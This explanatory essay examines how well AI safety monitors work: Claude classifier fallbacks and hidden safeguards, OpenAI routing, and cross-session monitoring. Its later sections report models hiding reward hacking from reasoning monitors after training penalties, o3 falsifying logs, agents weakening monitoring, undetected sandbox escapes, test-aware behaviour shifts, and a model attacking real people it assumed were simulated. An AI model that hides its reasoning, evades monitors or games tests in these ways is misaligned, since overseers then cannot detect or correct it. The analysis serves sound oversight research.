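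Anthropic's early data showed fallbacks in fewer than 5% of sessions. As The Hacker News (2026) points out, this figure includes justified fallbacks, so it is an upper limit on disruption, not a false-positive rate. Counting by session can also give a higher percentage than counting by request. If sessions averaged ten requests and each affected session had one fallback, 5% of sessions would be 0.5% of requests.

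The fallback rate varies widely between users. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that the testing company Artificial Analysis saw fallbacks on roughly 8% of the tasks in its Intelligence Index. According to a CSO report reposted on longform.social, Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, found that Fable passed his routine work on incident response, detection and basic forensics to Opus. Lee's experience suggests the classifiers responded more to the subject of cybersecurity than to any intent to attack, much as Schwarz's probes detected dangerous subjects.

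Anthropic chose this breadth deliberately. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a "safety margin" of probably harmless requests that the classifiers block to make it less likely that a harmful one gets through. Anthropic made this margin much larger for Fable than for any earlier launch. For biology, it blocked almost everything, because it thought misuse could be catastrophic and the alternative was to delay the model by weeks or months. In terms of the formula, Anthropic judged *b* to be enormous and used a fallback to keep *c* small.

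### Retuning the classifiers

| Date in 2026 | Change | Reported effect |
|---|---|---|
| 1 July | New cybersecurity classifier | Blocks a reported bypass in over 99% of cases, but flags more harmless coding and debugging |
| 7 August | Rewritten rules and new training for the biology classifier | About 85% fewer biology fallbacks |
| 1 September | Updated cybersecurity safeguards in Fable 5.1 | Roughly 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session for some users |

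The July change made false alarms more common. Amazon researchers had found a way to get Fable to identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. The US government then imposed export controls, and Anthropic suspended both models for more than two weeks. In Anthropic's own tests, several weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities, so the safeguards' failure had not exposed an ability unique to Fable. The failure still seriously harmed the company, which accepted more interruptions to ordinary programming to fix the safeguards.

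For the August update, Anthropic rewrote the classifier's rules to describe in more detail the harmless uses it should allow, consulted experts and trained the classifier on new data. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) says users should see far fewer fallbacks on symptoms, lab results and schoolwork. The daughter's question might well have gone to Opus in June, but should now usually stay with Fable. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still fall back, now to the newer Opus 5.

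An 85% fall in fallbacks could come from a more precise classifier or just a more lenient one. Anthropic says it checked that the new classifier still generally triggers on harmful and dual-use research, but the 85% figure doesn't measure misses. It also leaves out some of the people most affected, such as virologists with legitimate requests. Anthropic defines a false positive as a flag on content the classifier was not meant to catch. The virologists' requests are dual-use, so the classifier is working as intended when it sends them to Opus.

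Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) gives both the 85% and the 60% figures for September. The 85% figure probably refers to the August update again, since Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 says the new model has the same biology safeguards as Fable 5. The card also says that Fable 5.1's cybersecurity safeguards are still more likely to trigger than those of Opus 5. Axios quotes the founder of a company that routes requests between models, who said users wanted to rely less on Claude partly because of the interventions.

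Anthropic's own benchmark results give an idea of how much the remaining false alarms lower performance. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of 66 difficult computing tasks, Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9% and Fable 5.1 scored 55.8%, although they are the same model. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026) quotes Anthropic's explanation that earlier, less precise cybersecurity safeguards had intervened on some tasks, and notes that none of the tasks were about cybersecurity. The gap is about three tasks, but its exact size is uncertain because each score has a standard error of about two points.

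Another way to reduce false alarms is to consider who is asking. The million-conversation monitor has a precision of 7% when one conversation in 1,000 is sensitive. For a verified research institute where the share is one in 100,000, the same monitor's precision would be under 0.1%, so a fallback that makes sense for the general public might not make sense there. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* says the company is factoring in "account trust signals" as it refines the safeguards. Anthropic also runs verification programmes that give approved biologists and security specialists less restricted access. However, someone using stolen credentials would be trusted as if they were the account's owner.

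### What a separate classifier gains and loses

The record of Fable's classifiers is evidence of what users will tolerate from a trigger. Because the classifiers are separate systems, their record does not show how well Fable itself recognises sensitive requests.

Keeping the classifier separate from Fable has clear advantages for a live safeguard. A message that gets Fable to cooperate must also get past a classifier with different weights. Unlike Claude's self-assessment, the classifier can act before Fable has written anything. Anthropic can also retrain it without changing Fable, as it did within weeks in June.

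The classifiers require extra compute and are smaller and less capable than Fable. They may fail to recognize that a request about malware comes from someone cleaning up after an attack. Fable might make that distinction if prompted to, but a fallback based only on the classifiers doesn't use Fable's judgement.

Ignoring that judgement can also make the result less safe. The Fable 5.1 system card, as paddo quotes it, says that the model with fallbacks scored as slightly less aligned than Mythos 5.1 alone, because the fallback models answered some requests that Mythos would have refused. In one test against a strong simulated attacker, the safeguards sent 64% of requests to a fallback model. All the successful attacks came from the fallback responses, and none from the 2,826 responses Fable gave itself.

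This second result is weaker evidence than it looks, because the classifiers are supposed to send the most suspicious requests to the fallback model. Successful attacks would therefore be concentrated in its responses even if both models were equally robust. The comparison with Mythos alone is more informative, because it tests the same underlying model with and without the fallbacks. A good fallback model lacks the dangerous ability, but it also needs to resist manipulation and refuse at least what the main model would have refused. One possible remedy is to run each flagged request through Fable first and block it if Fable would have refused.

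The two kinds of signal can also work together. According to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, a probe first reads Opus 5's internal activations on every request, and anything it flags then goes through another check.

### Safeguards that users could not see

Unlike Fable's other safeguards, the original ones for frontier model development would make its help less effective without telling the user, for example by altering the prompt or adjusting the model's activations. They applied when a request appeared to concern building advanced language models. Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organisations, according to The Executive Brief's *Claude Fable 5 blocks “Hello” in under 5% of sessions, Anthropic admits*.

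The policy appeared in the system card and caused an outcry. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* called the visible filters frustrating but consistent, and the hidden ones the damaging part. Two days after the launch, Anthropic apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff" and said that flagged requests of this kind would now visibly fall back to Opus 4.8. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, welcomed the change but wanted Anthropic to drop this category of refusals.

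Anthropic had a technical reason for hiding the safeguards. Users can probe a safeguard they can see, so it has to be robust, and making it robust takes time and usually requires a broader classifier. A hidden safeguard can use a narrower classifier, which raises fewer false alarms. Silently recording Claude's self-assessments has a similar advantage.

But the hidden safeguard made answers worse, whereas recording a flag doesn't change them. A researcher flagged by mistake could spend days on bad code, with no reason to try another model or report an error. At 0.03% of traffic, such mistakes would be rare, but each would do more harm than a visible fallback. Anthropic would also lose the complaints it uses to correct its classifiers. Once users know that a company sometimes secretly weakens answers, they have reason to doubt every disappointing answer, including the great majority that no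 safeguard affected.

### OpenAI's routing of sensitive conversations

On 2 September 2025, OpenAI announced that ChatGPT would soon send some sensitive conversations, such as those with signs of acute distress, to a reasoning model like GPT-5-thinking, regardless of which model the user had chosen. It said its reasoning models follow safety guidelines more consistently and resist adversarial prompts better. The change added a new trigger to the router that ChatGPT already used to choose between faster chat models and reasoning models.

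Anthropic sends flagged requests to a model that can do less harm, while OpenAI sends them to one that should respond more carefully. A false alarm at OpenAI therefore doesn't necessarily produce a weaker answer, but it can change the tone and speed of a personal conversation, and it overrides the user's choice of model.

By the end of September OpenAI was testing the system. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said that it switches models message by message and only temporarily, and that ChatGPT tells users which model is active if they ask (quoted in Willison, 2025). Turley was responding to "strong reactions" to replies in conversations with GPT-4o, an older model. This notice was weaker than Anthropic's because someone who does not suspect a switch has no reason to ask. But a prominent notice might make a person in distress feel judged.

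Switching for one message at a time limits the damage from a false alarm but makes misses more frequent. Suppose the system wrongly flags 1% of harmless messages and catches 80% of messages written in distress, and that its errors are independent.

| Rule | Harmless messages rerouted, in a conversation of 20 | Distressed messages missed, in a conversation of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Switch for one message | 0.2 on average | 2 on average |
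| Stay switched after the first flag | 2 on average | 0.25 on average |

Staying switched after a flag reroutes about ten times as many harmless messages but misses only an eighth as many distressed ones. This trade-off may be worthwhile for acute distress, where one bad reply can matter a great deal. A developer could also keep the switch for a few messages and then return to the user's choice.

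OpenAI soon improved the default model as well. The *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025) says that an update on 3 October, made with the help of more than 170 mental health experts, reduced responses that fell short of the company's standards by 65 to 80%. A default model that recognises distress and answers well reduces the need for routing, and also helps when the router misses a message. It is unclear whether OpenAI still routes these conversations this way in late 2026.

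### Who sees the flagged conversations

Some misuse is visible only when many requests are viewed together. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data*, cites an operation against about 50 organisations in which an AI agent delegated attack tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials between sessions. A monitor that reads each request separately and then discards it could miss this kind of operation, even if it judged every request sensibly.

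For this reason, Anthropic introduced a 30-day retention period with Fable 5 for business customers whose conversations it had not previously stored. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* says that staff cannot read these conversations by default. A small group of approved reviewers can read them in controlled circumstances, for example after an automated flag, and a tamper-proof log records every access. The system deletes the data after 30 days, with exceptions for flagged conversations and legal obligations. A false alarm can therefore expose a harmless conversation to a reviewer and keep it in storage for longer.

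Many banks, hospitals and law firms found retention difficult to accept, because strict rules govern who may see their data. Anthropic developed Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with more than 100 customers, announced it in September 2026 and opened a public beta in November. It works as follows:

1. The customer stores prompts and replies in its own cloud account, under its own encryption keys.
2. Automated systems analyse a rolling window of this traffic for patterns across sessions and accounts, such as attempts to develop cyberattacks or signs of stolen credentials.
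3. When they find a pattern, they create a "Safety Case", which contains neither prompts nor replies.
4. The customer's own security team retrieves the case and investigates.

Pogorelec reports that staff at Anthropic and the cloud provider cannot read the conversations, and that Anthropic does not use them to train models or classifiers. Anthropic's *API and data retention* lists the system as the standard way for eligible organisations to use Fable 5.2 and its predecessors without the normal 30-day data retention.

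The arrangement moves the work of handling false alarms from Anthropic to the customer. As Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* puts it, "the alert queue is now yours to staff". The customer's team is better placed to do this work because it knows which security tests the company has authorised and which employees normally work at night. But Anthropic loses examples it could use to correct its classifiers, which was one of its reasons for keeping data.

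The design works well when the customer is the victim, as when someone steals a password or an agent exceeds its instructions. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* gives both credential theft and autonomous misbehaviour as reasons for the monitoring. The design works much less well when the customer is the offender, because the people who receive the flag may be the ones misusing the model. Checks on individual requests still apply to such a customer, but a long operation split across many requests can escape them.

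OpenAI has tested a similar system that sends the signal to OpenAI itself. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) describes Private Safety Processing, which looks for misuse across related interactions and sends OpenAI a narrow safety signal without the prompts or replies. OpenAI would learn of possible misuse by a customer but have little evidence to tell whether it was a false alarm. It would probably need the customer's cooperation before taking a step as drastic as closing the account.

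## Whether the signal survives disguise and training pressure

A monitor that does well in an ordinary test may do worse when users disguise their requests or when training has taught the model to stop showing that it has recognised a danger. A model can also behave differently because it suspects it is being tested, which makes the developer's measurements of the signal unreliable even if the signal itself is sound.

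### A disguise that works twice

Suppose someone disguises a request about poisoning a relative well enough that a chatbot answers it. The system then prompts the chatbot to judge whether the conversation was harmful, but the disguise that misled it the first time may mislead it again. O’Shei calls this a circular dependency. Self-assessment can catch such a request only if the disguise stops working when the chatbot reviews the conversation.

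High overall recall does not answer this objection. Suppose a company tests self-assessment on 1,000 disguised requests, with these invented results:

| | Requests | Flagged | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model refused | 900 | 882 | 98% |
| The model answered | 100 | 40 | 40% |
| Total | 1,000 | 922 | 92% |

The objection concerns the 100 requests that the model answered. Self-assessment missed 60 of those, so the overall recall of 92% does not answer the objection. A company that wants to know whether its model is fooled twice, first into answering a request and then into not flagging it, has to report recall on answered requests separately.

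One reply to the objection is that the verdict is a new judgment, about the whole conversation rather than the latest step, as when Claude flagged the ransomware it had just helped to write. Anthropic's small blocking test adds some evidence. Attackers succeeded at about 19 of 24 tasks when nothing stopped them, and silent self-assessment flagged 21 of the 24. If both figures describe the same attempts, only three went unflagged, so self-assessment caught at least 16 of the 19 successes.

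Asking the model for a verdict after it has answered helps most when the harm emerges over several turns. It helps much less when users misrepresent who they are, because the model has no more information about them than it had when it answered. Khullar and colleagues also found that models judge their own recent actions leniently, which further limits how much the question helps.

Another reply is that an attacker can't learn from a verdict that the system only records. Even if the company closes the account after 200 conversations, the attacker learns only that something in the 200 looked wrong. This protection lasts only while the company keeps the verdict out of its live safeguards, because each block based on it would reveal something about the silent monitor. Open-weight models lack this protection, because whoever runs them decides whether to use a monitor.

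The company can also run independent monitors alongside the self-assessment. O'Shei expects companies to keep both: the model's own checks for subtle misuse over many turns, and fixed controls "that the model cannot talk itself out of". For the pill dispenser, a fixed control could be a lock that never releases more than the day's prescribed dose, whatever the agent has concluded. Such a lock is very reliable, but someone has to foresee the harm and express it as a simple limit, which is much harder for written advice than for tablets.

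A probe is only partly independent of the model that the disguise is meant to mislead, since it reads that model's activations. Researchers have defeated activation monitors in experiments, so a probe shouldn't be the last line of defence. It can still add a lot to another monitor. The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected for Gemini missed 42% of red-team attacks, and a prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 21%. Flagging whatever either one flagged would leave about 9% of attacks undetected if their misses were unrelated, and 21% if the probe missed everything Flash missed.

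Persistent attackers push the result towards the worse figure because they reuse only the disguises that get past both monitors. Even so, red-teamers found only one serious weakness in 198,000 attempts against Anthropic's combined probe and classifier. The concern that monitors may share weaknesses is therefore a reason to use self-assessment alongside other monitors rather than to leave it out.

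### When a penalty reaches the reasoning

Training can weaken a signal even without an attacker. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a case at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts (reward hacking) was accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning. Open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

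Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives more detail, which Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes. The training run was small and was not part of any production model. Over its course, features of the model's solutions associated with reward hacking became 26% more common. If shortcuts themselves increased by that much, every 100 at the start became 126 by the end:

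| | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcuts taken | 100 | 126 |
| Mentioned in the reasoning | 89 | 80 |
| Not mentioned | 11 | 46 |

A monitor that caught every shortcut the model mentioned would have raised 89 flags at the start and 80 at the end. A developer who watched only the flags would have concluded that the model was behaving slightly better, when it was actually taking more shortcuts and hiding four times as many as before.

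The 61% refers to the frequency of hacking-related terms. That frequency fell much further than the share of shortcuts the model mentioned, which fell from 88.8% to 63.6%. The model probably still mentioned most of its shortcuts, but in fewer or milder words. If so, a monitor that searched for hacking-related terms would have lost more of its ability to detect shortcuts than one that assessed the meaning of the text.

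Google also did a similar run for comparison, in which mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant after the reasoning was no longer visible to the training process. This makes it likely that the penalty caused the change, rather than the model becoming less talkative with training. These runs were small, so the percentages may not hold for a large model, but the direction matches an earlier result from OpenAI. *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) found that penalising a model's "bad thoughts" did not stop most of its misbehaviour and made it hide its intent.

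### Why hiding can pay better than honesty

The effect follows from arithmetic. Suppose a shortcut earns one extra point and the penalty for a detected shortcut is two points. The grader detects 90% of the shortcuts that the model mentions in its reasoning, but only 30% of those it doesn't mention.

| What the model does | Average reward, compared with honest work |
|---|---|
| Works honestly | 0 |
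| Takes the shortcut and mentions it | 1 − 0.9 × 2 = −0.8 |
| Takes the shortcut silently | 1 − 0.3 × 2 = +0.4 |

Training reinforces whatever scores highest, which here is the silent shortcut, even if the model never plans to deceive. If a shortcut gains *g* points and the grader notices a share *d* of the silent ones, honest work scores highest only when the penalty is larger than both *g*/*d* and the gain from any shortcut the model mentions. With these numbers, the penalty would have to exceed 3.3 points. The developer rarely knows *d*, because a grader that misses silent shortcuts can't count them.

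The same reasoning applies to a probe or a self-assessment. If developers penalised a model whenever a probe gave a high score, the model could raise its reward by becoming safer or by changing its activations so that the probe gave a low score anyway. If they penalised Claude for every reply it flagged in its own self-assessment, it could raise its reward by judging its replies more leniently. Anthropic's training for self-assessment avoids this particular incentive because it rewards accurate verdicts, whether or not they flag the conversation.

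Developers therefore try to keep their monitors' results out of the training reward. Google cites its accident to show why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. OpenAI's account of its internal monitoring has a section on monitoring agents "without incentivizing obfuscation or evasion". In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), OpenAI warns that training against either written reasoning or probes may make a model better at avoiding detection. The company instead uses what its models write openly to check new detection methods, while that writing is still legible.

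This restraint has a drawback, since the developer may see a problem in the reasoning and still decline to train on that evidence directly. It also doesn't remove all the pressure. OpenAI points out that developers turn the misbehaviour they catch in use into tests and improve their models on those tests. Suppose a model misbehaves in 100 ways and the monitors catch 80 of them. If the developers fix those 80, the model is much safer, but the same monitors will catch none of the remaining 20.

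After such training, a model may behave badly less often because it has stopped scheming (hiding misaligned aims) or because it has learned to hide its scheming better. Apollo Research, which studies scheming, notes that the two can look identical. In a scenario that tempted OpenAI's o3 model to falsify logs, misaligned actions fell from 95.2% to 0.7% between an earlier stage of training and release, while reasoning about oversight or grading fell from 54.9% to 2.7%. OpenAI could not yet tell whether the model had learned better reasons for acting well or had stopped writing down the old ones.

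The words a model uses for oversight can also change during training. During its training, o3 increasingly used words such as "watchers" and "scoreboard" to refer to oversight and grading, and OpenAI's researchers needed extensive manual review to notice. A keyword trigger built at the start of training would have missed these words.

### What models can leave unsaid

A penalty can teach a model to hide information only if the model can complete its task without writing that information down. Monitorability is AISI's term for how well people can tell what a system is doing. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) reports that some of the properties it depends on are weakening faster than AISI's researchers had expected.

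The Chinese news article *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (凤凰网科技, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, without writing out any working, solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The previous best among the models AISI had tested was about six minutes. Noticing that two morning doses are dangerous takes far less thought than solving such problems, so an empty chain of thought is weak evidence that a model has missed a risk.

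Recent models are also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, though they struggle to do so over tens of thousands of words. AISI measured this ability under explicit instructions and has no figure for how often models omit content this way in ordinary use. Developers can overlook the ability. Cheng points out that nobody knew at Gemini 3.1 Pro's release that it was unusually good at controlling its written reasoning, because the benchmark that measures this did not yet exist.

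AISI also asked models to escape a simulated sandbox, a restricted environment for running software, while a monitor checked their actions but not their reasoning. In the most weakly protected version, 45% of the attempts by Claude Mythos 5.2 succeeded without an alert, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The 45% excludes the 64% of runs in which the model refused, so about 16% of all its runs ended in an undetected escape. AISI tested a pre-release version of the model with its safeguards turned off. A newer model, whose developer AISI did not name, reached 32%.

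These results concern what a model does, so they provide little direct evidence of whether it recognises a dangerous request. They still matter because developers would have to rely more on monitors that read only actions if written reasoning stopped showing recognition. The monitor still caught nearly all the attempts that needed the most complicated actions. AISI considers monitoring useful, especially where misconduct is hard to hide or needs long reasoning, but sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself.

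OpenAI reported that its agents had tried to alter their own records and weaken internal monitoring. Their reasoning remained transparent in those cases, so a monitor that read it could still have seen what they were doing. The evaluation organisation METR found no evidence that any agent had successfully tampered with its reasoning.

### When the model suspects a test

Developers measure recall with tests, and current models often consider whether they are being tested. Mythos 5.2 did so in 96% of its runs in one of AISI's pre-release tests. Gemini 4 Argon wrote during AISI's tests that evaluators were reading its chain of thought. OpenAI found that its agents wrote noticeably less reasoning when told that a monitor was watching, so a trigger that searches the reasoning has less to find.

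A model can consider that it is being tested without acting differently. Anthropic had an investigator with interpretability tools examine transcripts of its behavioural audits, and a judge scored whether awareness of the test had shaped a real choice. Cheema (2026) reports in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that it had in 43% of Mythos 5.2's transcripts, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. Cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

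The direction may depend on what the model thinks the test is for. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (Zhuang and Aranguri, 2026) ran the open model Qwen3-32B 500 times on each of 55 harmful requests, chosen because they drew the most remarks about testing, and sorted the runs by what the model wrote about being tested.

| What the reasoning said about a test | Share of runs | Refused |
|---|---|---|
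| Nothing | 65.1% | 34.7% |
| A test of what the model can do | 10.4% | 42.6% |
| A test of what the model will refuse | 10.9% | 79.8% |
| Both | 7.2% | 54.1% |
| A test, purpose not stated | 4.0% | 77.2% |

*The remaining runs were too short to grade.*

A model has a reason to show its skill when it thinks someone is testing that skill, and a reason to refuse when it thinks someone is testing its limits. Part of the gap in refusal rates arises because some requests prompt more remarks about one kind of test than the other. Weighting every request equally still leaves a large gap, with refusal rates of 48.7% for tests of skill and 73.6% for tests of limits.

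To test whether the remarks affect behaviour, Zhuang and Aranguri inserted each kind into reasoning that had contained none. Compliance differed by 21.9 points between their main pair of remarks. According to the paper's results section, remarks about safety tests made the model comply more, but according to its discussion, they made it refuse more. The experiment supports the claim that the model's idea of the test affects compliance, but the contradiction leaves it unclear which idea makes the model more cautious.

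Refusal is also only a proxy for recognition, but a change in refusal rates would directly affect a trigger that counted refusals. Qwen refused about 45% of the time overall and 34.7% of the time when it didn't mention a test. If it behaved in ordinary use as it did when it didn't mention a test, the test would overstate the trigger's recall by about ten percentage points.

Suspicion can also make a model look worse than it is. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how agents handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles in tests and in comparable real work at OpenAI. All six models did worse in the tests, and the gap was largest for the models that most often stated a wrong belief about what the test measured. Telling a model only that it was being tested made no significant difference, but telling it the correct purpose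 and telling it an incorrect one moved its results substantially in opposite directions.

In a small experiment on Claude, reported in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), Fable 5.2 took a forbidden shortcut in 34% of runs, but in 7% when the prompt began with a line about a benchmark. The same line changed Fable 5.1's rate only from 57% to 53%. The line also stated that the benchmark measured the agent's behaviour, which nearly gave away the purpose, so Fable 5.2's change fits Hsu and Arnesen's finding better than it first appears to. Peralice calls the work very tentative, and it covers a single environment.

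### What suspicion does to measured recall

Suppose a model suspects a test in a share *s* of the sensitive test cases and a share *t* of the sensitive conversations in real use. Let the monitor's recall be *R*₁ when the model suspects a test and *R*₀ when it does not. If the cases are otherwise alike,

measured recall − recall in use = (*s* − *t*)(*R*₁ − *R*₀).

Suppose the model is suspicious in 96% of sensitive cases in the test (*s*) and in none of them in use (*t*). If the monitor catches 80% of sensitive cases when the model is suspicious and 50% when it isn't, its recall is about 79% in the test but 50% in use. If the two rates were swapped, its recall would be about 51% in the test and 80% in use.

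A larger test would not correct this error. The error is also very hard to detect in a small test, because only 20 of 500 sensitive cases would be free of suspicion. A recall of 50% measured on 20 cases has a standard error of 11 points, so the developer would have only a rough estimate of recall on such cases.

Zero is a reasonable guess for *t*, at least if we count only suspicion that models put in writing. In OpenAI's samples, reviewers confirmed reasoning about oversight or grading in about 0.01% of internal coding conversations and 0.03% of ChatGPT's turns. Unwritten suspicion could be more common. A developer could look for it with internal readouts similar to Anthropic's, then sort test cases by suspicion and report recall for each group.

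A probe may also learn to detect the model's suspicion that it is being tested, rather than its recognition of sensitive content. This can happen when the sensitive texts in the training set look like test questions and the harmless ones look like ordinary messages. The probe would then score well on the next benchmark but miss the daughter's message about the heart tablets, which doesn't look like a test question. Labelled examples from real traffic guard against this better than another benchmark does. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) similarly lists simulated deployment and monitoring of internal use alongside the company's fixed tests.

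The opposite mistake, taking a real situation for a test, can be more dangerous. In July 2026, during a security evaluation at AISI, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues recreated the situation in simulation for *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident* (2026). The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it stated, when asked directly, that doing so would harm real people.

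Asking the model directly brought out a recognition that had not stopped the attack, which is another reason to ask an agent before it acts. But a monitor that accepted the model's claim that the situation was a simulation would have dismissed the danger. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating the bad behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when the model reasons that it is in a simulation. If the agent running the pill dispenser reasons that the father is probably not real, a reviewer should check the case before the agent dispenses any tablets.
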